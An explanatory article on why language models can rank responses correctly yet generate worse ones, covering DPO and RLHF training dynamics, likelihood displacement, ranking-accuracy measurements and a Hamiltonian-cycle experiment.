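# Why language models can rank responses correctly yet fail to generate the better ones

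## What does it mean for a model to rank well but write badly?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write answers to questions and judge answers that others have written. A model can often tell which of two answers is better, yet write something closer to the worse one when given the same question afresh. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for how much better a model judges answers than it writes them. The gap can be zero or negative.

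Developers have models grade answers during training, criticise and revise their own drafts, and monitor other models. Each use rests on an assumption about how judging relates to writing. But whether a particular model has a gap between the two depends on how one measures them. The four common ways to get a ranking from a model can rank the same pair of answers differently.

### From probabilities to preferences

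A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over every response it could give. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws an end marker. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

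A model trained only on internet text imitates both the good and the bad in what it read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be aware of the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A model should therefore be able to recognise some things that it doesn't write, and preference training is supposed to teach it which ones.

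A model's rankings are checked against preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one that a rater marked as better (chosen) and one marked as worse (rejected). These marks are opinions, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets rely on a single rater or release only the majority verdict, so a "correct" ranking often means agreement with one person.

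Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the following method standard at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked outputs for another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its own samples scored higher. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training.

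Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning used in RLHF. It trains the policy on stored pairs of responses to increase the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model. The last stage of RLHF learns from on-policy responses, which the model generates during training, while DPO usually learns from off-policy responses, which come from another source or an earlier version of the model. Both methods are only part of current practice. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, places preference training between instruction tuning and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

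### Four ways to get a ranking out of a model

The most direct way to measure how well a policy ranks two responses is to compare the probabilities it gives them. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one. Length distorts this measure badly. If each token has probability 0.8, a response of 100 tokens is about 70,000 times less probable than one of 50 tokens, regardless of quality, and raters tend to choose longer responses. Researchers can correct for length, but there is no clear way to sample from the corrected probabilities, so the corrected figure is a weaker guide to what the model will write.

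The implicit reward measures change. It compares the policy with the reference model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable than it used to be. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response probability 0.001 and the rejected one 0.010, and training moves these to 0.002 and 0.008. The chosen response has doubled and the rejected one has lost a fifth, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. The trained model will still write the rejected response four times as often. Chen and colleagues regard the raw probabilities as the more practical test for this reason, since users get samples from the policy and never from the ratio.

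An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes, a small linear layer maps the network's internal state at the last token to one number, and training pushes that number up for chosen responses and down for rejected ones. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, and researchers use the term for implicit rewards too. In RLHF the reward model is a different network from the policy, so a claim that "the model" ranks well after RLHF could refer to either one. The two kinds of reward model can rank differently even when they start from the same language model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models with the same data and loss. Their accuracies differed,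 and the implicit ones usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses.

The last method is to ask a language model for its judgment. This model, called a prompted judge, might be told to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Some judges instead see a single answer and reply yes or no when asked if it is correct.

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can contradict the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes simple cases of this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Asked whether olives are fruit, the model answered no, although "fruit" was its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of". It agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of".

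A mismatch between ranking and generation is not always a fault. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right, and a good judge should accept both, yet anyone writing an answer will use the common phrase far more often. Similarly, a question asking for an example of a noble gas has seven correct answers. A model judging them can rate each as correct with near certainty, but when it generates an answer, it has to divide a total probability of one among them. On instruction-following prompts in the same paper, the raw probabilities of Gemma-2-9b-it put a correct response above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Correcting for how probable each response was without any prompt raised the figure to 81%. The test used only 20 prompts and an older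 open model, but much of the apparent failure to rank evidently came from some correct sentences being rare.

### Measuring what a model writes

Researchers measure generation separately from ranking, usually by win rate for open-ended requests. Win rate is how often people, or a judging model, prefer a model's responses to those of a comparison model. It means little unless the comparison model is specified. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

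When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can report single-sample accuracy, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. They can also report coverage, or pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. To choose one answer from the samples, best-of-N has a judge score all N and returns the one with the highest score. The result therefore depends on both the model that writes the answers and the judge.

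A model's accuracy on a single sample, its coverage (how often a batch of samples contains a correct answer), and the accuracy of a selector choosing from that batch can differ widely. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that on 441 hard problems, a single sample was correct 24% of the time, a batch of 16 contained a correct answer 69% of the time, and a trained selector choosing from the 16 was correct only 38% of the time. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage by more than eight percentage points but the selector's accuracy by only about a tenth of a point. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported the same pattern on mathematics problems, where coverage eventually passed 95% but majority voting and reward models stopped improving before 100 samples.

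Confusingly, some authors call this second shortfall the "generation–verification gap". *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as pass@K minus the success rate after selection. A large gap in this sense means that the model writes correct answers but the judge fails to find them, which is nearly the opposite of ranking well but writing badly.

### An example with numbers

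Suppose that, for some prompt, a model gives an excellent answer a probability of 0.001, a fair answer 0.0005, and mediocre answers the remaining 0.9985. The model ranks the excellent answer above the fair one, giving it twice the probability, but generates it only once in a thousand attempts on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance that a batch of $N$ samples contains an answer of probability $p$ as $1 - (1 - p)^N$. By this coverage formula, the excellent answer appears in about 9.5% of batches of 100 and 63% of batches of 1,000. A 95% chance of seeing it takes roughly 3,000 samples.

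Now compare a model that gets the ranking wrong. It gives the excellent answer probability 0.2 and the fair one 0.3.

| | Correct ranking | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the excellent answer | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the fair answer | 0.0005 | 0.3 |
| Excellent answer in 1 sample | 0.1% | 20% |
| Excellent answer in a batch of 10 | 1% | 89% |
| Excellent answer in a batch of 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
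| Excellent answer in a batch of 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

On this pair the better writer has a ranking accuracy of zero.

Adding more pairs to the test would not necessarily expose the problem. If the 0.9985 is spread evenly over 10,000 mediocre answers, each has a probability of about 0.0001. The excellent answer is then more probable than any other single answer, and the fair one comes second. The model ranks every pair of unequal quality correctly, yet 99.85% of what it writes is mediocre. A ranking covers only the answers being compared, while what the model writes depends on the whole distribution, including thousands of answers that are not in the test.

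Best-of-N can get excellent answers from such a model, but it needs many samples and an extremely precise judge because those answers are so rare. If a judge always accepts excellent answers and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, 100,000 samples will yield about 100 excellent answers and about 1,000 wrongly accepted ones. An accepted answer picked at random is then excellent only about 9% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise that percentage. Even with a perfect judge, the number of samples needed depends on how often the model generates excellent answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N can come close to a better policy if the sampling model gives that policy's responses enough probability. The number of samples in the guarantee grows in proportion to how much the sampling model underweights those responses.

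### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

The arithmetic is the same for every task, but judging might be easier than writing for different reasons in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap.

A factual gap is the difference between how well a model recalls a fact and how well it recognises it. A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital when asked. Obscure facts make better examples. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Researchers can mark such answers objectively and can in principle trace the knowledge to particular training text.

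A computational gap arises when finding a solution requires a search but checking one does not. Given a map of towns and roads, you can check that a proposed round trip visits every town exactly once by following its route, but finding such a trip may mean trying a great many routes. Davidson and colleagues describe generation as provably harder for many such problems. That is too strong, because whether it must be harder is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. In practice, the difference is often large. We can again mark answers objectively, although the skill draws on scattered training examples and is hard to trace to any one of them.

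Most readers know the aesthetic gap from their own lives, because people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Davidson and colleagues note that language models, too, have preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own without being able to match them. Since aesthetic quality has no answer key, a model "ranks correctly" when it agrees with the raters. The natural measure of its writing is a win rate, which also depends on raters.

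Preference datasets do not separate these kinds. Two drafts of a eulogy may differ in both their dates and their prose, but the rater records a single judgment. Ranking accuracy over thousands of such pairs therefore averages over gaps that may have quite different causes.

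## After preference training, does a model give more probability to the better answer?

Preference training is supposed to make chosen responses more probable than rejected ones, but Chen and colleagues found in May 2024 that it often had not. Most of the preference-trained open models they examined, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of the pairs in common preference datasets.

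Random guessing would score 50% on pairs of responses. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, has four responses to each prompt, and a model had to put all four in exactly the right order. A random order would be correct only about 4% of the time, so a low score on UltraFeedback is weaker evidence of poor ranking than a low score on pairs.

The models used as starting points for preference training rarely ranked responses well either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses alone, a common step before preference training, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. This is unsurprising, since a model that sees only chosen responses learns nothing about how they differ from rejected ones. Preference training therefore starts with a model that ranks many pairs in the wrong order, and it has to reverse those rankings.

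### How well perfect training would do

Even perfect training might leave some pairs in the wrong order, because RLHF and DPO both hold the policy close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues worked out the policy $\pi^*$ that perfect training would produce:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

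Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen one. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The formula applies to both RLHF and DPO. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a quality score and the difference between two responses' scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other.

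Perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor that grows with the raters' agreement. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference model makes the rejected response 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen response, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the rejected response is still about 380 times as probable. If 75% prefer it, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the chosen response becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

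Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy for four models on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. The result depends on $\beta$, so the idealised figures below are medians over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Model | Raw accuracy | Idealised raw accuracy | Length-normalised accuracy | Idealised length-normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
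| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models fell between 19 and 59 percentage points short of the ideal. Some of that gap may come from the estimate of $\alpha$. Three out of three raters preferring a response doesn't mean that nearly everyone would, and the formula is very sensitive to near-unanimous agreement. The idealised figures could therefore be too high when there are few raters.

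Raw accuracy can fall below 50% just because the chosen responses tend to be longer. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised the four scores by 11 to 14 points, but only to just above chance.

Chen and colleagues studied ranking accuracy because it had motivated the design of many preference-training methods and because DPO optimises it fairly directly. They do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality, and point out that a model could get a high ranking accuracy by becoming a good classifier of preference data and still write poor text.

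### How the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong

DPO trains a policy by reducing the following loss on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The expression in the large brackets is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Any change that increases the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's reduces the loss.

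Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, $\ln[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)]$. The loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + c\right]\right)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm inside the brackets is zero or more. That happens exactly when the loss is at or below $-\ln \sigma(\beta c)$, the flipping condition that Chen and colleagues prove. If the reference model has no preference, $c$ is zero and the condition holds from the start. As $c$ grows, the maximum loss that satisfies the condition shrinks quickly.

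For example, take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair whose log-probabilities change as follows:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −121 | −0.1 |
| Rejected response | −110 | −118 | −0.8 |

The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 0.7, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40. But the rejected response is still about 20 times as probable as the chosen one (a gap of 3 in log-probability), down from about 22,000 times before training. For the chosen response to become more probable, the loss would have to fall below $-\ln \sigma(1)$, or 0.31.

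A larger starting error makes the target far harder to reach. With $c = 50$, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Long responses can easily produce a $c$ this large. If every token has probability 0.8, $c$ reaches 50 when the chosen response is about 225 tokens longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that the hard-to-learn pairs were much longer than the easy ones, which also tended to have less ambiguous labels.

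"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports that DPO training corrected few wrong rankings. The experiments used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. For Pythia 2.8B, validation loss reached its lowest point when fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had been corrected. Until then, training mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise, and most developers would have stopped training by then.

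The loss also puts less weight on a pair once its implicit reward favors the better answer. In the numerical example, the weight on the pair's gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.33 even though the model still ranks the pair wrongly. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) makes this its main criticism of DPO. The reference model sets a different target for each pair, and the target is too easy when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO can also keep training unnecessarily on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly.

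A smaller $\beta$ would let the policy move further from the reference model. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove that for a broad family of losses, the best policy ranks two responses correctly if $\beta$ is no larger than the difference in their learned scores divided by the log-ratio by which the reference model favours the worse response. However, the theorem describes a perfectly optimised policy, and Chen and colleagues' models were far from perfectly optimised.

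### Where the probability goes

Both responses in the example lost probability, including the one raters chose. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the two change relative to each other. Since a policy's probabilities sum to one, other responses must have gained probability.

During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They regard it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and as catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement is a separate problem from the failure to correct wrong rankings, because a model can rank a pair correctly while both responses in the pair become less likely.

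The simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, but this was harmless because most of what replaced it was "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

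The cause is how a model turns its internal state into probabilities. Each token has a vector, and a token becomes more probable as the internal state aligns more closely with its vector. Training on a preference pair pushes the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token, and it can make a token with the opposite meaning more probable.

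For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. To test the score, researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by it and trained models on groups of 512. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

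Displacement made models less safe when Razin and colleagues tried to train them to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model and marked refusals as better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as OLMo had learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop.

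In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use what they call the squeezing effect to explain a related loss of probability, which occurs when training pushes a response down. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down C. The standard gradient raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's score rises ten times as much as B's. After one large step (a step size of 1, if training can adjust the scores directly), the probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. C loses less than one percentage point, while B loses almost five. A gains all of this probability, even if it is a bad choice.

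DPO often lowers the probability of text that was already unlikely. If another model or a person wrote the rejected response, the policy may give it very little probability even before DPO. Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and recorded the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. But over eight epochs (passes through the data), the total log-probability of the most likely token at each point in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63. When so much probability goes to the top tokens, the model can start repeating itself, and those tokens need not belong to a good response.

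They also tried training the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability does less harm. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimiser that limits movement along them.

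A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always bad. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a preference label doesn't show whether both responses were good, both were bad, or only one was good. If both were bad, a model ought to write both less often. They added an estimate of how much better the chosen response was. Two of their methods had higher win rates than DPO, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the size of the quality gap isn't enough to tell whether the responses were good, since two terrible responses can differ by the same amount as two excellent ones.

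### When better ranking goes with worse writing

If probability can move to responses outside the training data, ranking accuracy on stored pairs may be a poor guide to what a model writes. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. To measure win rate, they periodically collected 500 responses from the model and had GPT-4 compare them with another model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

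The model's own writing was getting worse while its loss on test data was still going down. This was not ordinary overfitting, because the model was still getting better at the DPO task, even on pairs it had never seen.

Another experiment varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference model from the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the reference model had more influence. With less influence, the policy could fit the preference pairs more easily, but it also moved further from its starting point.

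Chen and colleagues suspect that training too hard to widen the margin between stored responses damages writing abilities that the model acquired before preference training. Likelihood displacement would produce the same pattern, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations. The experiments also use only one small model, prompts from the training data and a single automated judge, so the two measures could diverge at a quite different point with other models, prompts or judges.

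### Why training on a model's own responses helps

On-policy data changes which responses training pushes down. In the three-token example, suppose the model has sampled A, the 90% token, and a rater has rejected it. After one step of the same size, A falls to about 88%, B rises from 9% to almost 11%, and C rises slightly. The probability A loses goes to the alternatives instead of to a single favourite. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason on-policy DPO often works better than training on stored responses from other sources.

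On-policy pairs are also more relevant because they compare responses the model might actually write, so correcting how it ranks them affects its output directly. If the model has changed a lot, old pairs may contain responses it almost never produces. Chen and colleagues' results favour methods that collect fresh pairs and update the reference model during training.

But the refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, and refusal rates still collapsed. Razin and colleagues also trained the same models on responses that other models had written and people had labelled. With those off-policy pairs, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates did not collapse. The two responses in a pair therefore need to be clearly different, and the model needs to be likely to write them. A model that already behaves fairly consistently often won't produce such a pair.

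Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples does not entirely remove the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. The analysis gives each token an influence score that can identify harmful tokens before an update. The effects are harder to follow than in DPO because the responses change at every training step.

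### When the policy cannot express the right preferences

Better data and longer training would not fix every case. The argument that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy holds only if the policy can represent any set of probabilities. A real language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing one response's probability will change others.

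*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Their true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The policy has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three equally likely.

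Suppose nearly all the preference data compare the first response with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$. If $\theta$ reaches 0.5, the first response has a probability of about 51%, the third 31%, and the second, which is the best of the three, 19%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, and the policy now wrongly ranks the first response above the second. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$, because it would take into account how the probabilities of all three responses change.

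The failure in this example comes from which pairs the dataset includes. The raters made no mistakes, and the failure would remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If most of the comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction.

A policy with one parameter is much simpler than a language model. Gopalan and colleagues tested the idea on real language models with a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers account for preferences that the policy can't express, so those preferences distort its probabilities less. The team trained models on UltraFeedback and tested whether they favoured the chosen responses in RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO made accuracy 8.2% worse than the base model's, whereas AuxDPO made it 18.4%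 better. For Llama 3.1-8B, DPO improved accuracy by 14.3% and AuxDPO by 32.4%.

The improvement carried over to answers the model wrote itself. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This fits the theory, although AuxDPO's extra adjustable numbers might also help for other reasons.

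RLHF has a weakness too, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each policy by its true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
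|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Policy cannot represent the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can win |

Online DPO, which collects new preference pairs as the policy changes, does not always improve on ordinary DPO when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it does no better, even with a sampling scheme designed to help it. When the policy and the reward model are limited in equivalent ways, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

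RLHF can have another advantage over DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues describe a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the true reward. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, while a reward model fitted to use few features can achieve roughly $(k \log d)/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92. A reward model can ignore the irrelevant features, but DPO has to learn the reward through the policy's probabilities, which can obscure the fact that only a few features matter.

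### Newer models and training objectives

Later measurements vary more than those in the 2024 study, partly because researchers have changed both the training objectives and the tests. In November 2025, Deng and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on held-out UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data. DPO models ranked 65% to 82% of the pairs correctly. Models trained with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, ranked 78% to 84% correctly.

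These figures are hard to compare with the 40% to 42% that Chen and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw probability but treat length-normalised scores as if they always gave the same order, which they may not when the responses differ in length. The datasets also differ, and two of the four setups used training responses written by the starting model.

The same DPO models did much worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style. They ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style. On hard pairs, where the better response had the worse style, they ranked only 13% to 19% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall averages of 53% to 56% hide this strong and consistent preference for style. AMaPO, the method Deng and colleagues propose, trains the model most strongly on pairs it still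 ranks incorrectly. It raised accuracy on the hard pairs to between 16% and 25%, so even the improved models usually favoured the better-styled response.

Models that ranked responses better did not reliably have higher win rates in these experiments. On the base version of Mistral 7B, α-DPO had the highest RM-Bench average, 58.4%, against 56.5% for SimPO. But its length-corrected win rate, based on an automated judge's comparisons of the models' writing, was 17.2%, against 21.5% for SimPO. AMaPO did well on both measures, with an RM-Bench average of 58.1% and a win rate of 24.3%.

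In a paper published in October 2026, Haldar and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the full rankings. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B put 51.6% of pairs in the right order by length-normalised probability. Training raised this to between 54% and 57% across six versions of their objective. The model gave the best of the five responses the highest probability 23.9% of the time before training and at most 28.9% afterwards, compared with 20% for random guessing.

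Haldar and colleagues found that PL-DPO, an existing method that extends DPO to rankings of several responses, made every model they tested slightly better at ranking. The effect on the models' writing varied much more. After training, Llama 3B's responses beat those of its base model 69% of the time. Llama 8B's won only 48.6% of comparisons, which is too close to 50% to show a change with 805 test prompts. The best of the new objectives raised those win rates to 95% and 55%.

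All these measurements come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Calculating ranking accuracy requires the probability that a model gives to every token of a response someone else has written, and companies rarely provide this for their strongest models. The mathematics of the DPO loss applies at any size, but these experiments can't show how often a much larger model starts with the wrong ranking or how much of its probability is displaced by training.

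## Can a model learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce any?

A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, because its implicit reward gives every response a score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (July 2025), Razin and colleagues found that a model could judge answers almost perfectly without producing a single correct one. They were testing whether learning to judge hard problems requires learning to solve them, which seemed possible because raising a correct answer's reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model.

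### The Hamiltonian cycle experiment

The experiment used graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the links that visits every point exactly once, like the tour of towns described earlier. Each prompt listed the points and links of a ten-point graph. The chosen response was an ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not.

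The researchers first linked the points in a random circuit so that every graph had a solution. They then added each remaining possible link with a probability of 0.2. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, both as an explicit reward model and as a policy with an implicit reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
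| Reward accuracy on 200 new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not tested | 0 |

To test generation, the team sampled one answer from the policy for each of the 1,200 prompts. No answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, even on graphs for which the model had seen a solution in training. Graphs with 8 or 12 points gave similar results, as did other values of $\beta$.

The policy had no successes in 3,600 attempts across all three seeds, which suggests a success rate below about 0.1%. A random ordering of ten points follows any particular cycle only about once in 181,000 tries, so the policy could have been much better than random guessing and still have scored zero.

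The judging task may also have been fairly easy. These graphs have about 17 of the 45 possible links, so a wrong ordering picked at random would need about six links that don't exist, and a judge has to notice only one of them to reject it. Wrong orderings with a single missing link would be a harder test.

### How a perfect judge can be a poor writer

Razin and colleagues also prove that this combination is possible in general. They call a reward score a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it gives every correct response at least $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. The proof constructs a policy whose implicit reward does this. It takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and divides all the probabilities by a number $Z$ so that they still sum to one:

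$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

The earlier formula for the implicit reward gives every correct response a score of $\delta - \beta \ln Z$ and every incorrect one a score of $-\beta \ln Z$. The difference is $\delta$, so the reward ranks every such pair correctly. Since $Z$ is greater than one, the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

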